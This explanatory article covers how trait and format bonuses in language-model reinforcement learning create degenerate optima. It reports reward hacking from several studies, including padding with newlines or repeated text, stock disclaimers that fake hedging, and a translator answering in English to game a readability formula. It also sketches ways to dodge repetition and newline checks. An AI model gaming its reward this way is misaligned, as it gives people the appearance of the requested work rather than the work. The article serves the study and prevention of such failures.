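# Degenerate optima from trait and format bonuses in language-model rewards

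## How a bonus for a trait changes what a model is trained to do

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After training the model on existing text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to prompts, a reward model gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model may be a second neural network that has learned from human comparisons which of two answers people prefer, or a simple rule that checks, for example, whether the final number in a mathematics answer is right.

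Developers often want more than a good answer. They may also want it to be shorter, longer, more cautious, in a fixed layout, or in one language throughout. The direct way to get this is to measure the property, multiply the measurement by a weight, and add the result to the reward. The added term is a trait bonus, and a penalty is a bonus with a negative weight. The practice is common. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists published rewards for response length, format, style, grammar and readability, and notes that developers with several goals to balance typically resort to a fixed weighted sum.

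Training then raises the sum, regardless of why developers added the second term. The highest-scoring behaviour may be a degenerate optimum, meaning one that defeats the purpose of the bonus. For example, a model may earn its reward for caution by never answering anything. There is now a good deal of evidence on whether developers can, in practice, add a preference for a trait without creating a degenerate optimum, but the difficulty already follows from how the reward is calculated.

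### From a score to a changed model

For any prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. Researchers call the model the policy and each response sampled from it during training a rollout.

The standard formalism of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Yang and colleagues apply this to text generation by treating the prompt plus the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The new state is the old one with that token appended. The reward is typically zero until the response ends, when the model receives a single reward for the whole response. Developers commonly set the discount factor γ to 1, so that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Because only the final reward matters in this setup, one can also treat the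 entire response as a single action. Researchers call this the contextual bandit view, and *From r to Q* (2024) presents it alongside the token-by-token view. The bandit view is enough for working out which finished responses a reward favours.

One widely used algorithm for turning scores into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt it samples a group of G rollouts, obtains their rewards r₁ to r_G, and gives each rollout an advantage:

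$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes a rollout with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network about the size of the policy to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Researchers call subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation group normalization. Because the mean is subtracted, only differences within the group matter, so adding 5 to every reward changes no advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small bonuses when rollouts barely differ in anything else, which causes further problems.

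### The objective with a bonus in it

Left alone, this procedure would pile all its probability onto whatever scores highest. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

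This is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts probability on responses that the reference model would rarely produce. A coefficient β sets the price. Write q(x, y) for the quality score of a response, t(x, y) for its trait score and w for the weight on the trait. Training with a bonus then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big(q(x,y) + w\,t(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

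where the first part is the average combined reward over the policy's own responses.

This problem has an exact solution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which built a training method on it, gives it for any reward r, and so it holds for r = q + wt:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving the formula for r gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

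The optimal policy reweights the reference model by multiplying each response's probability by an exponential of its reward. For two responses that differ in trait score by Δt, a bonus multiplies the odds between them by exp(wΔt/β). Since β is usually small, this factor gets large quickly. With β at 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 would multiply the odds by about 22,000.

DeepSeek used that KL coefficient for the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025); *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. The formula is only a guide for these runs, because GRPO normalizes the rewards before using them and applies the KL penalty separately. But the reward itself was an ordinary sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. DeepSeek later added a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language.

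### Three answers to one question

Suppose a user asks whether thawed chicken can go back in the freezer, and only three answers are possible. Answer A is correct and mentions the one condition that matters. Answer B is also correct, but has so many qualifications that the main point is hard to find. Answer C contains only caveats: circumstances differ, the user should be careful, and an expert would know more. The developers have added a bonus for hedging (expressing uncertainty). The table gives invented scores, then the optimal probabilities for three weights, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces each answer equally often.

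| Answer | Quality | Hedging | Probability, w = 0 | Probability, w = 0.5 | Probability, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 2.0 | below 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

Without a KL penalty, the best answer is the one with the highest sum. A scores 1.0 + 0.3w and B scores 0.7 + 1.0w, so B overtakes A at w = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. C scores 2.0w and overtakes B at w = 0.70. The best answer changes only at these two weights, and each change is abrupt.

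Each threshold is the quality lost per unit of hedging gained. Going from A to B lowers quality by 0.3 and raises hedging by 0.7, a loss of 0.43 per unit. Going from B to C lowers quality by 0.7 for one more unit. A weight of 0.5 rewards the policy for adding hedging wherever each unit lowers quality by less than 0.5. That limit is the same at any level of hedging, even when the reader already has enough caveats.

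With a KL penalty, the switch is gradual. At w = 0.5, the combined scores are 1.15, 1.20 and 1.00. Dividing by β, taking exponentials and normalizing gives the probabilities in the table, about 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08. Average quality falls from 0.99 without the bonus to 0.75 with it. The switch also starts before B overtakes A in combined score. At w = 0.4, A still has the highest combined score, but B's probability has already risen from 0.05 to 0.44, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would wrongly think the bonus harmless.

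GRPO gradually moves the model towards the same result. If a group contains each answer once, the advantages without the bonus are 1.03 for A, 0.32 for B and −1.35 for C. With the bonus at w = 0.5, they are 0.39, 0.98 and −1.37, so the update pushes the model most strongly towards B.

In the table, the KL penalty hardly protects against C once w reaches 1, because the reference model is uniform. A real reference model seldom produces an answer made only of caveats. Suppose it gives A with probability 0.6, B with 0.399 and C with 0.001, and w is still 1, where C has the top score. The optimal policy then produces C only 5% of the time when β = 0.1, but 50% of the time when β = 0.05. So the penalty can prevent a degenerate optimum, but it does so by penalizing rare answers regardless of quality, and it would penalize an excellent answer that was equally rare by the same amount.

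Two features of real training weaken the protection further. First, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps while training its R1 models, so the penalty measured distance from a moving point. If each round between replacements reached its optimum, the exponentials would multiply, and after four rounds of the table's example at w = 0.5, B would have 88% of the probability instead of 57%. Real rounds stop well short of the optimum, so this is an upper bound on the effect. Second, each training step in those runs sampled 512 rollouts (16 for each of 32 questions), so a kind of answer that turns up only once in a thousand rollouts would still appear in about two steps out of five. Whenever it outscored its group, the update would make it more common.

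The same problem occurs with other imperfect rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. The large model's score rose and then fell, while the score being optimized kept rising. In their setting, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the large model's score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes this problem from overfitting, because the policy does improve on the metric, even on new prompts, but the metric is an imperfect measure of quality. Developers who use a trait bonus know about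 this imperfection from the start, since a trait such as hedging is not all that makes an answer good.

### Why the safe kind of bonus cannot express a preference

A classical result in reinforcement learning identifies which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe an early example of one that changed it. In a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle, researchers rewarded an agent for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In Klassen's simplified version, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step and a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then give a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat them indefinitely.

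The repair is to charge for the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that it works in general. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay for each move from s to s′ the amount

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A policy is optimal with these extra rewards if and only if it is optimal without them. On the bicycle, the backward step now loses 4 instead of 1, so a step forward and a step back together lose 2, as they would with no bonus, and circling no longer increases the total reward. The paper also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates in full: for any extra reward that lacks this form, there are transitions and a base reward for which no policy that is optimal with the extra reward is optimal without it. This is a worst-case result. For example, a hedging bonus with w = 0.3 and no KL penalty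 lacks the form, but A is still the best answer.

A trait bonus cannot have the safe form over a whole response. With γ = 1, the bonuses for successive tokens are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. The intermediate potentials cancel in the sum, leaving the final potential minus the initial one. The initial state s₀ is the prompt x. The theorem for the undiscounted case assumes a single final state that the agent never leaves, and Klassen's slides set its potential to zero. Every response to x therefore receives the same total, −Φ(x), whether it is A, B or C.

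A constant of that sort doesn't affect which answers the policy makes more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* includes a lemma that, for the objective with a KL penalty, two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy. In GRPO, the constant disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. A hedging bonus has an effect only if it gives B more than A. This changes the ranking of finished answers, which potential-based shaping never does by construction.

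Using the hedging score itself as the potential does not get round this. If Φ equals w times the hedging in the text so far, each new caveat adds reward as it appears. At w = 0.5, answer C would collect 1.0 along the way, but the final state has potential zero, so the last move subtracts the whole 1.0. The bonus therefore leaves the optimum unchanged, unless the developer drops that last subtraction, which restores the original bonus but gives it in steps.

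Shaping in the strict sense is useful for making language models learn faster. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) supplements the single score at the end with reward signals during the response, and it uses the 1999 theorem to prove that a policy optimal for the new signal is also optimal for the old reward. Writers on language models often use the word more loosely. Yang and colleagues classify length, format and style rewards as reward shaping, which they describe as biasing an agent "without substantially altering the optimal policy". That description is hard to accept for a trait bonus, because the reason to add one is to change which policy is optimal.

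Giving a bonus only once does not restore the guarantee either. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone avoids the endless accumulation of reward seen with the circling bicycle, but can still change which course of action scores highest. It also notes that bonuses that recur at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. A hedging score that counts caveats is a recurring bonus. Although it involves no loop, the tenth caveat earns as much reward as the first.

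### Excess, imitation and neglect

A trait bonus is meant to move the optimum, but the new optimum can be a bad one. The model can learn to show too much of the trait, to imitate it superficially, or to neglect the main task. A developer has to measure different things to tell which has happened.

Answer C is too cautious. Its caveats are real, and readers would rate it high for caution, but they would also say they wanted less. The term w·t(x, y) keeps rising at the same rate as the trait increases, whereas the usefulness of nearly any trait levels off and then declines. Gao and colleagues describe this pattern for length. Longer answers may be reliably better within the range that a reward model has seen, but stop being better somewhere outside it. In other experiments, they saw optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. Some later work tries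 to find the turning point, called the proxy point, and hold the reward component there.

A model can get the bonus by imitating the trait, because the reward depends on a measurement of it. Suppose the hedging score counts phrases such as "it is possible that", and add a fourth answer, D, which is answer A with a stock disclaimer at the end that gives no information about what is uncertain. Say the disclaimer lowers quality slightly, to 0.9, and raises the hedging score to 1.0. D then beats A at any weight above 0.14, and in the earlier example, with four equally likely answers and w = 0.5, it takes 81% of the probability. This time, readers who judged the caution for themselves would disagree with the score, and that disagreement is how one detects an imitation. A model could exploit DeepSeek's language-consistency reward in the same way, at least on paper, because padding the reasoning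 with idle words in the right language would raise that language's share just as well as translating the stray foreign words.

When a trait and its imitation would score equally well, a policy ends up at the imitation mostly because it is easier to produce. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit their rewards, groups inflated politeness, verbosity and formatting tricks together. It says they all arise because surface features are easier to generate than better reasoning, so probability moves towards them. Yang and colleagues mention responses that copy the transition words and logical markers of careful argument without making an argument. They also warn that each term added to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit.

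Neglect of the main task can occur even when the trait is genuine and present in a sensible amount. Part of it comes from the tradeoff between A and B, where more caution lowers quality. Another part arises during learning, before the policy reaches an optimum. Suppose a mathematics problem is so hard that all 16 rollouts get it wrong. The correctness reward is zero for all of them, so it drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean. If there is a format bonus, it then supplies the entire advantage, and the policy is trained only on format using the problems where it most needed to improve at mathematics. The total reward can rise while this happens, so developers have to track the main score separately.

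A fall in the main score may still be a trade-off the developers intended. When DeepSeek compared training with and without the language-consistency reward, the model trained with it performed slightly worse, but the company kept the reward because people found single-language reasoning easier to read. B's lead at w = 0.5 could be a similar trade-off for a developer who does value caution at half a point of quality. At w = 0.8 the winner is C, and the same developer has formally accepted that trade-off too. Hardly anyone would defend that answer, so the rate was acceptable between hedging scores of 0.3 and 1.0 but not beyond that range, and a single weight cannot represent this difference.

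## Bonuses for longer answers

Length is the easiest trait to reward, because a program can count words without judging them. Developers have wanted longer outputs because people and reward models often prefer the longer of two answers, and because models that write out more reasoning before answering tend to solve harder problems. But a word count can't distinguish the material developers wanted from filler. Several research groups have described what their models wrote when rewarded for length.

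### Length as the whole reward

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, wanted to know why models trained on human preferences give longer answers. In one experiment they discarded the learned reward model and used a score that depended only on the number of tokens in the response y:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The score reaches 1 at a target length L and falls linearly on either side. The experiments used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets, with a different target for each: WebGPT (general questions, 156 tokens), Stack (technical questions, 250 tokens) and RLCD (conversations, 120 tokens). Language models standing in for human annotators then compared the new answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

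The models rewarded only for length won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Those trained with the learned reward model won 58%, 58% and 63%, so rewarding length alone reproduced nearly all of the measured improvement.

Extra length alone does not explain this. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, those answers won only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although they were longer than the length-trained model's answers. Without the KL penalty, the average answer on RLCD grew from 98 tokens to 163, well past the target, and the win rate fell from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive text, which the starting model seldom writes, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. They also warn that the simulated annotators may favour length, which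 makes the win rates weak evidence of better answers.

They tried the opposite intervention too, adding a length penalty to the learned reward R:

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

N is the intended maximum answer length, and σ is a running average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch. Each extra token therefore lowers the reward by σ/N. Training converged only on RLCD, where answers averaged 72 tokens, compared with 94 after ordinary training and 59 for the starting model. The simulated annotators chose the penalized model over the ordinary one in only 44% of comparisons. On the other two datasets, the reward did not rise during training, and variants such as a fixed penalty beyond a length threshold failed in similar ways.

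On WebGPT, only 2% of the reward gain from ordinary training came from improvements among answers of similar length, so a penalty that cancelled the effect of length would have left almost nothing to learn. That is a simple explanation for the WebGPT result, but it fits Stack less well, because about half of the gain there was unrelated to length.

### What happened without a target

In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) used a length reward equal to the number of words divided by 100, with no target length. They trained for up to 5,000 steps and report that the earlier experiments ran for at most 400. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of human judges. That model's score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, while the length reward kept rising.

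Under the length reward, the model began to repeat itself. When asked why turkey became the official Thanksgiving food, it printed the same paragraph about turkeys and holiday meals twice in a row. Kim and Seo then multiplied the length reward by the share of the answer's trigrams (three-word sequences) that were distinct. This reduced the repetition, but the model often added irrelevant material instead. They next multiplied the reward by a relevance score, which compares a separate retrieval model's numerical representations of the question and the answer.

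Their final version keeps the product of length, distinctness and relevance for open-ended questions. For questions with a constrained or factual answer, it replaces the length term with similarity to a reference answer.

The first four columns of figures in the table describe models trained on the Anthropic-HH dataset. GPT-4 judged relevance and compared the models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The last column comes from parallel runs on the AlpacaFarm dataset and shows how closely outputs matched reference answers on a range of other language tasks.

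| Reward | Tokens per answer | Repetition of four-word sequences | Relevant sentences | Win rate | Score on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 126 | 0.05 | 85.9% | 15.9% | 34.9 |
| Length | 351 | 0.32 | 76.5% | 16.9% | 7.4 |
| Length × distinctness | 285 | 0.17 | 81.6% | 20.3% | 13.1 |
| Length × distinctness × relevance | 305 | 0.13 | 84.8% | 23.2% | 22.6 |
| Split by type of question | 243 | 0.09 | 85.1% | 23.4% | 34.9 |

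When length was the only reward, the model's score on other tasks fell by almost four-fifths. A developer could easily have missed this drop, because GPT-4 preferred the length-trained model to the starting model on a separate set of 80 questions, with a win rate of 67.5%.

Kim and Seo multiplied the scores so that each would limit the others. This works against repetition because an answer has two fewer trigrams than words, so length times distinctness is roughly the number of distinct trigrams divided by 100. A 100-word paragraph scores about 1 whether the model prints it once or three times. Adding the two scores would give one copy 1 + 1 = 2 and three copies about 3 + 0.34 = 3.34, so repetition would still raise the total. In their comparison, adding the components of the final reward instead of multiplying them lengthened the average answer from 165 tokens to 199 and lowered the score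 on other tasks from 34.9 to 31.4.

The product removes the gain from repeating text, but new text earns as much as before, so irrelevant material came next. Adding the relevance score did not prevent answers that stayed on topic but ran too long. When asked for three antonyms of "laureating", the model trained on all three factors listed at least seven words, including "honoring" and "praising", which are closer to synonyms. The model trained with the final version gave three.

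That last improvement came from removing the length bonus on questions where length had no value. The choice of questions mattered, since the score on other tasks fell to 28.4 when the researchers assigned question types at random. The reference answers probably also helped by giving the reward some information about content. However, the reward model used as the judge is only a proxy for people, as Kim and Seo acknowledge, and their final reward still grows without limit as answers to open-ended questions get longer.

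### Longer reasoning on problems the model cannot solve

By 2025, many developers were training models to write a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning) before answering. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and competition mathematics problems. A plain reward of 1 for each correct answer already made the reasoning longer, until it exceeded the limit on response length and accuracy collapsed, so they wanted a reward that would control length.

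They wanted correct answers to score above wrong ones, and short correct answers above long correct ones. Among wrong answers the order was reversed, with longer ones losing less, to encourage the model to keep thinking when it was unlikely to be right. For a response of L tokens, with a maximum of L_max, the reward is

$$R = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

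Here r₀ is the reward at zero length and r_L is the reward as the length approaches the maximum. In the main runs, the reward for a correct answer fell from 2 to 1 as the response got longer, while the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0. A response that hit the limit of 14,336 tokens received −10.

This cosine reward stabilized length and accuracy, and the model did better on test problems than with the plain reward. But with more training, it started to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. The researchers counted the word "alternatively" as a sign of trying another approach, and the model also began to use it less often.

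The formula shows how strong the incentive was. On a problem the model never solves, stretching the response from a quarter of the limit to three quarters raises the reward from −8.5 to −1.5. Now suppose the model solves a problem with probability p, and extra tokens do nothing to change p. Writing c for the cosine, the expected reward is

$$p\left(1.5+0.5c\right) - 5(1-p)(1+c)$$

Since c falls as the response grows, longer responses earn more whenever 5(1 − p) > 0.5p, or p < 10/11. The model therefore gains from useless length on any problem it solves less than about 91% of the time. Yeo and colleagues observed the same tendency in training. When accuracy was low, the cosine reward increased response length more, the model repeated itself more, and they needed a stronger repetition penalty.

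Their penalty applies to exact copies. A program scans the response for sequences of 40 tokens that have already appeared and subtracts 0.05 from the reward for every token in such a repeat. The length reward for a wrong answer rises by at most about 0.0011 per token, so the penalty for a copied token is at least 45 times the length reward it can add.

The researchers applied each penalty to the repeated tokens themselves, because a single penalty for the whole response would not show the model where the error was. They also discounted the penalties, so that a repeat has less influence on the training of much earlier tokens. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy was 55.7% with no discount and 57.8% and 58.0% with the two discounts they tried. The run that combined the cosine reward with the repetition penalty had better test performance and shorter reasoning than the run with the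 cosine reward alone.

In another run, Yeo and colleagues kept the repetition penalty but changed the cosine reward so that correct answers earned more as they got longer, from 0 up to 10. Length still increased explosively, and performance on some tests dropped because the model had become less able to finish within the space allowed.

### Blank lines in a chart-reading model

Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) encountered the problem in *Chart-RVR* with a much smaller length target. They used GRPO to train models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to answer questions about charts. A response had to name the type of chart, reconstruct the data behind it, and reason step by step. One of several rewards was 1 if the response was between 150 and 400 tokens long and 0 otherwise.

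Some models padded their responses to the rewarded length with newline characters or by repeating the same reasoning step. This often happened when a small model that did not reliably write out its reasoning was suddenly rewarded for much longer output. The padding usually appeared early in training and could cause the model to collapse permanently, even though the padded responses still earned the full length reward.

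Sinha and colleagues replaced the single threshold with steps so that the model would lengthen its reasoning gradually. A response now earned 0.5 from 100 tokens and the full 1.0 once it passed 150. Under the original rule, a model that normally writes 60 tokens earned nothing until a rollout passed 150, and filler is an easy way to add that many tokens. The lower step likely helps because such a model might reach 100 tokens by reasoning a little more. Sinha and colleagues also gave zero reward to any response with more than five newlines in a row.

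The finished model was trained with the whole set of rewards, including those for reconstructing the data and for following a reference line of reasoning. It beat a model trained on worked examples on all six chart benchmarks, so padding had not ruined it. A model trained with only the rewards for accuracy, format and length did worse than the worked-examples model on all six.

### Why models pad, and why prohibitions leave gaps

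Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy reweights the reference model's responses according to their reward, so a bonus that depends only on length doesn't change the odds between two equally long responses. The bonus makes longer responses more likely, but their content depends on what the reference model already tends to write at that length.

A modest target can work well under these conditions. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues raised the average answer length from 100 to 118 tokens, a length at which the starting model could presumably still write sensibly. But when a small model has no promising approach left on a hard problem, most of the ways it could continue are useless. If all its attempts fail, the correctness reward does not discourage padding.

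Padding is probably also easier to learn. Blank lines lengthen the answer to any question, so updates from thousands of different prompts can all reinforce the same few tokens. A useful extra step, such as checking a sum by another method, differs from problem to problem and takes some skill. Repetition is also easy to sustain, because language models tend to continue a loop once it has started. Inside the loop, the policy and the reference model both assign high probability to the next copied token, so each copy adds little to the KL penalty. Most of the penalty comes from starting the loop. The KL penalty may therefore protect less well against very long responses than Singhal and colleagues found at moderate lengths.

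Repairs that target padding directly have to define it in terms a program can check, and each definition misses some padding. A model could avoid the 40-token repetition penalty by changing one token in every 40, or get past the newline check by putting a word after every fifth newline. Neither paper reports these evasions, and a crude check may be enough if it keeps the easiest trick from increasing the reward throughout training. Kim and Seo's experiments are better evidence of the general problem, because each time they removed one kind of unwanted length, another remained.

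*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that names the emotions a person is showing. The reward was based on matching a list of correct words. It was not meant to favour length, but the scoring method ignored synonyms and every additional word improved the chance of a match, so the model produced long lists of emotions. The researchers multiplied the reward by a penalty based on the number of emotion words in the answer and in the correct list, rather than targeting a particular form of padding. They tried a strict version of the penalty and two looser ones. They could do this because the labelled data showed how many words an answer needed, which is seldom known for an explanation or a proof.

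Developers still use length bonuses. The one in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) applies only to wrong answers, which it penalizes in proportion to how far they fall short of a target length. The target for each problem is the length of the original model's response plus a fixed increment. Wrong answers beyond the target receive no length term, so padding can raise the reward only up to that point. Below the target, though, the term gives a repeated paragraph the same credit as a new approach, and it does so on the problems where the model is most likely to have nothing better to write.

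A result from the same month suggests that padding is avoidable when the reward measures something closer to the purpose. *LongR* (2026) trained models to consult long documents and gave them extra rewards for the usefulness of what they read. It checked whether the models copied out long irrelevant passages to collect more of these rewards, using a test in which a single fact is hidden in up to 128,000 tokens of unrelated text. Their reasoning was about as long as that of models rewarded only for the final answer, and slightly shorter at some document lengths. The test is favourable because a hidden fact is easy to tell apart from the text around it. Copying might be harder to rule out where many passages are partly relevant.

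## A readability bonus in translation

A program can count words exactly, but developers who want to reward readability have to estimate it with a formula, and the estimate can be badly wrong for text unlike the kind the formula was designed for. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to translate English into accurate, easy-to-read Japanese, but one of the models ended up answering in English.

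### An English answer to a Japanese task

The reward was the sum of two scores, BLEURT and jReadability. BLEURT is a neural network that compares a translation with a reference translation and estimates how well the two agree in meaning. jReadability is a formula that estimates how easily a learner of Japanese could read a text. Ichihara and colleagues used GRPO to train three models of about 3 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5, and Sarashina 2.2, which specializes in Japanese.

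The main example comes from Llama. The source sentence said that technology had changed people's lives over the past decade and that many now work from home. After GRPO, the model produced a simpler English sentence that left out working from home. The table compares this output with one from a model trained with the paper's alternative method, which normalizes each score separately.

| Answer | Readability | BLEURT | Sum |
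|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase (GRPO) | 0.99 | 0.57 | 1.56 |
| Japanese translation (separate normalization) | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1.09 |

The formula explains the high readability score. The documentation for PyPI's *jReadability*, a Python version of the measure, gives it as

$$11.724 - 0.056\,s - 0.126\,c - 0.042\,n - 0.145\,v - 0.044\,p$$

where s is the average number of words per sentence and the other letters are percentages: c for Japanese words of Chinese origin, n for native Japanese words, v for verbs and p for particles. Higher scores mean easier text. If the program finds no Japanese words, verbs or particles in an English sentence, only the sentence length counts against it. The 14-word paraphrase would then score 10.94, although the easiest level defined for real Japanese ends at 6.5. Ichihara and colleagues report scores on a smaller scale, but the paraphrase came out near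 the top there too. They describe the model as first avoiding difficult Japanese words and eventually avoiding Japanese characters altogether.

BLEURT was supposed to prevent this, but it scored the English answer only 0.12 below the Japanese one. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) documents a similar weakness in COMET, another neural translation metric. COMET can score a translation in the wrong language far above an empty answer or a random sentence in the right language. The paper recommends running a language detector and giving such translations a score of zero. BLEURT may have deducted so little because the English paraphrase keeps part of the meaning.

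The paraphrase scores 0.47 higher than the Japanese translation on the plain sum, so maximizing that sum would have favored the paraphrase.

### Why readability outweighed accuracy

Since only differences within a group affect GRPO's advantages, the score that varies more has more influence. In the runs that Ichihara and colleagues plotted, that was always readability. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of component Rᵢ, and σ that of the summed reward. Their Theorem 1 gives the correlation between a component and the advantage A:

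$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}, \qquad X_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,R_j)$$

The proof starts from the covariance of Rᵢ with the summed reward, which is σᵢ² + Xᵢ. GRPO divides the summed reward by σ, so the covariance with the advantage is (σᵢ² + Xᵢ)/σ. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing this covariance by σᵢ gives the correlation. When the components are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ. The theorem assumes unlimited rollouts per prompt, whereas the translation runs used eight.

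For news texts, the standard deviation was 0.205 for Llama's readability scores and 0.064 for its BLEURT scores. These figures describe the spread across different texts, so they are only a rough guide to the spread between rollouts. With these figures, and assuming the two scores are uncorrelated, the theorem gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.95 for readability and 0.30 for BLEURT.

The problem gets worse if more readable answers tend to be less accurate. If the two scores have correlation ρ, BLEURT's correlation with the advantage is (σ_B + ρσ_J)/σ, where B stands for BLEURT and J for jReadability. When ρ is below −σ_B/σ_J, or about −0.31 for the news texts, BLEURT's correlation with the advantage is negative and GRPO on average favours the less accurate rollouts. Ichihara and colleagues found a negative correlation between the two scores during training, though it was far from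 −1. The Sarashina results fit this account. With six rollouts per prompt, GRPO raised readability from 0.70 to 0.87 while BLEURT fell from 0.66 to 0.64.

Ichihara and colleagues also tested Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation of the sum. They prove that its advantages have the same correlations with the components as GRPO's, because dividing every rollout's score by the same number cannot change a correlation. Dr. GRPO failed in much the same way on Llama, so the division did not cause the imbalance.

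A component may also vary a lot because it is noisy. In a simpler experiment, an agent chose repeatedly among 50 options, and three rewards measured the value of each choice with random errors that had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The researchers subtracted a tenth of the noisiest reward from the middle one to make the problem harder. GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all, even though the least variable one was the most precise measurement.

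### Normalizing each score separately

The method that Ichihara and colleagues propose, MO-GRPO, applies group normalization to each of the K reward components and then adds the results:

$$A_g^{\mathrm{MO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_i(q,o_g) - \mathrm{mean}_{\mathbf{o}}\,R_i(q,\mathbf{o})}{\mathrm{std}_{\mathbf{o}}\,R_i(q,\mathbf{o})}$$

Here q is the prompt, o_g is one rollout and **o** is the whole group. Their Theorem 2 states that

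$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A^{\mathrm{MO}}) = \frac{1+Z_i}{\sqrt{K+Y}}$$

where Zᵢ is the sum of Rᵢ's correlations with the other components, and Y is the sum of all the Zᵢ. If the components are uncorrelated, both are zero and each component has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its original scale. For two components this is 0.71. If the two have a correlation of ρ, each has a correlation of √((1+ρ)/2) with the advantage, which is never negative.

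In an example from the paper, three outputs score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on one reward and 0.15, 0.13 and 0.05 on another. Applying the GRPO formula to the summed rewards gives advantages of −1.26, 0.07 and 1.19, so training favours the third output. (The paper prints other values, which do not follow from its formula.) Normalizing each reward separately before summing gives −0.30, 0.46 and −0.16, so training favours the second.

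Separate normalization therefore changes what the model is trained to prefer, because it gives each component a weight of 1/σᵢ that GRPO recalculates for every prompt. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly describes a related method as implicit reward weighting that leaves conflicts between rewards in place. Multiplying a component by a positive constant no longer affects the advantages. This helps when combining ready-made metrics with arbitrary scales, but it also cancels a weight that a developer deliberately set low.

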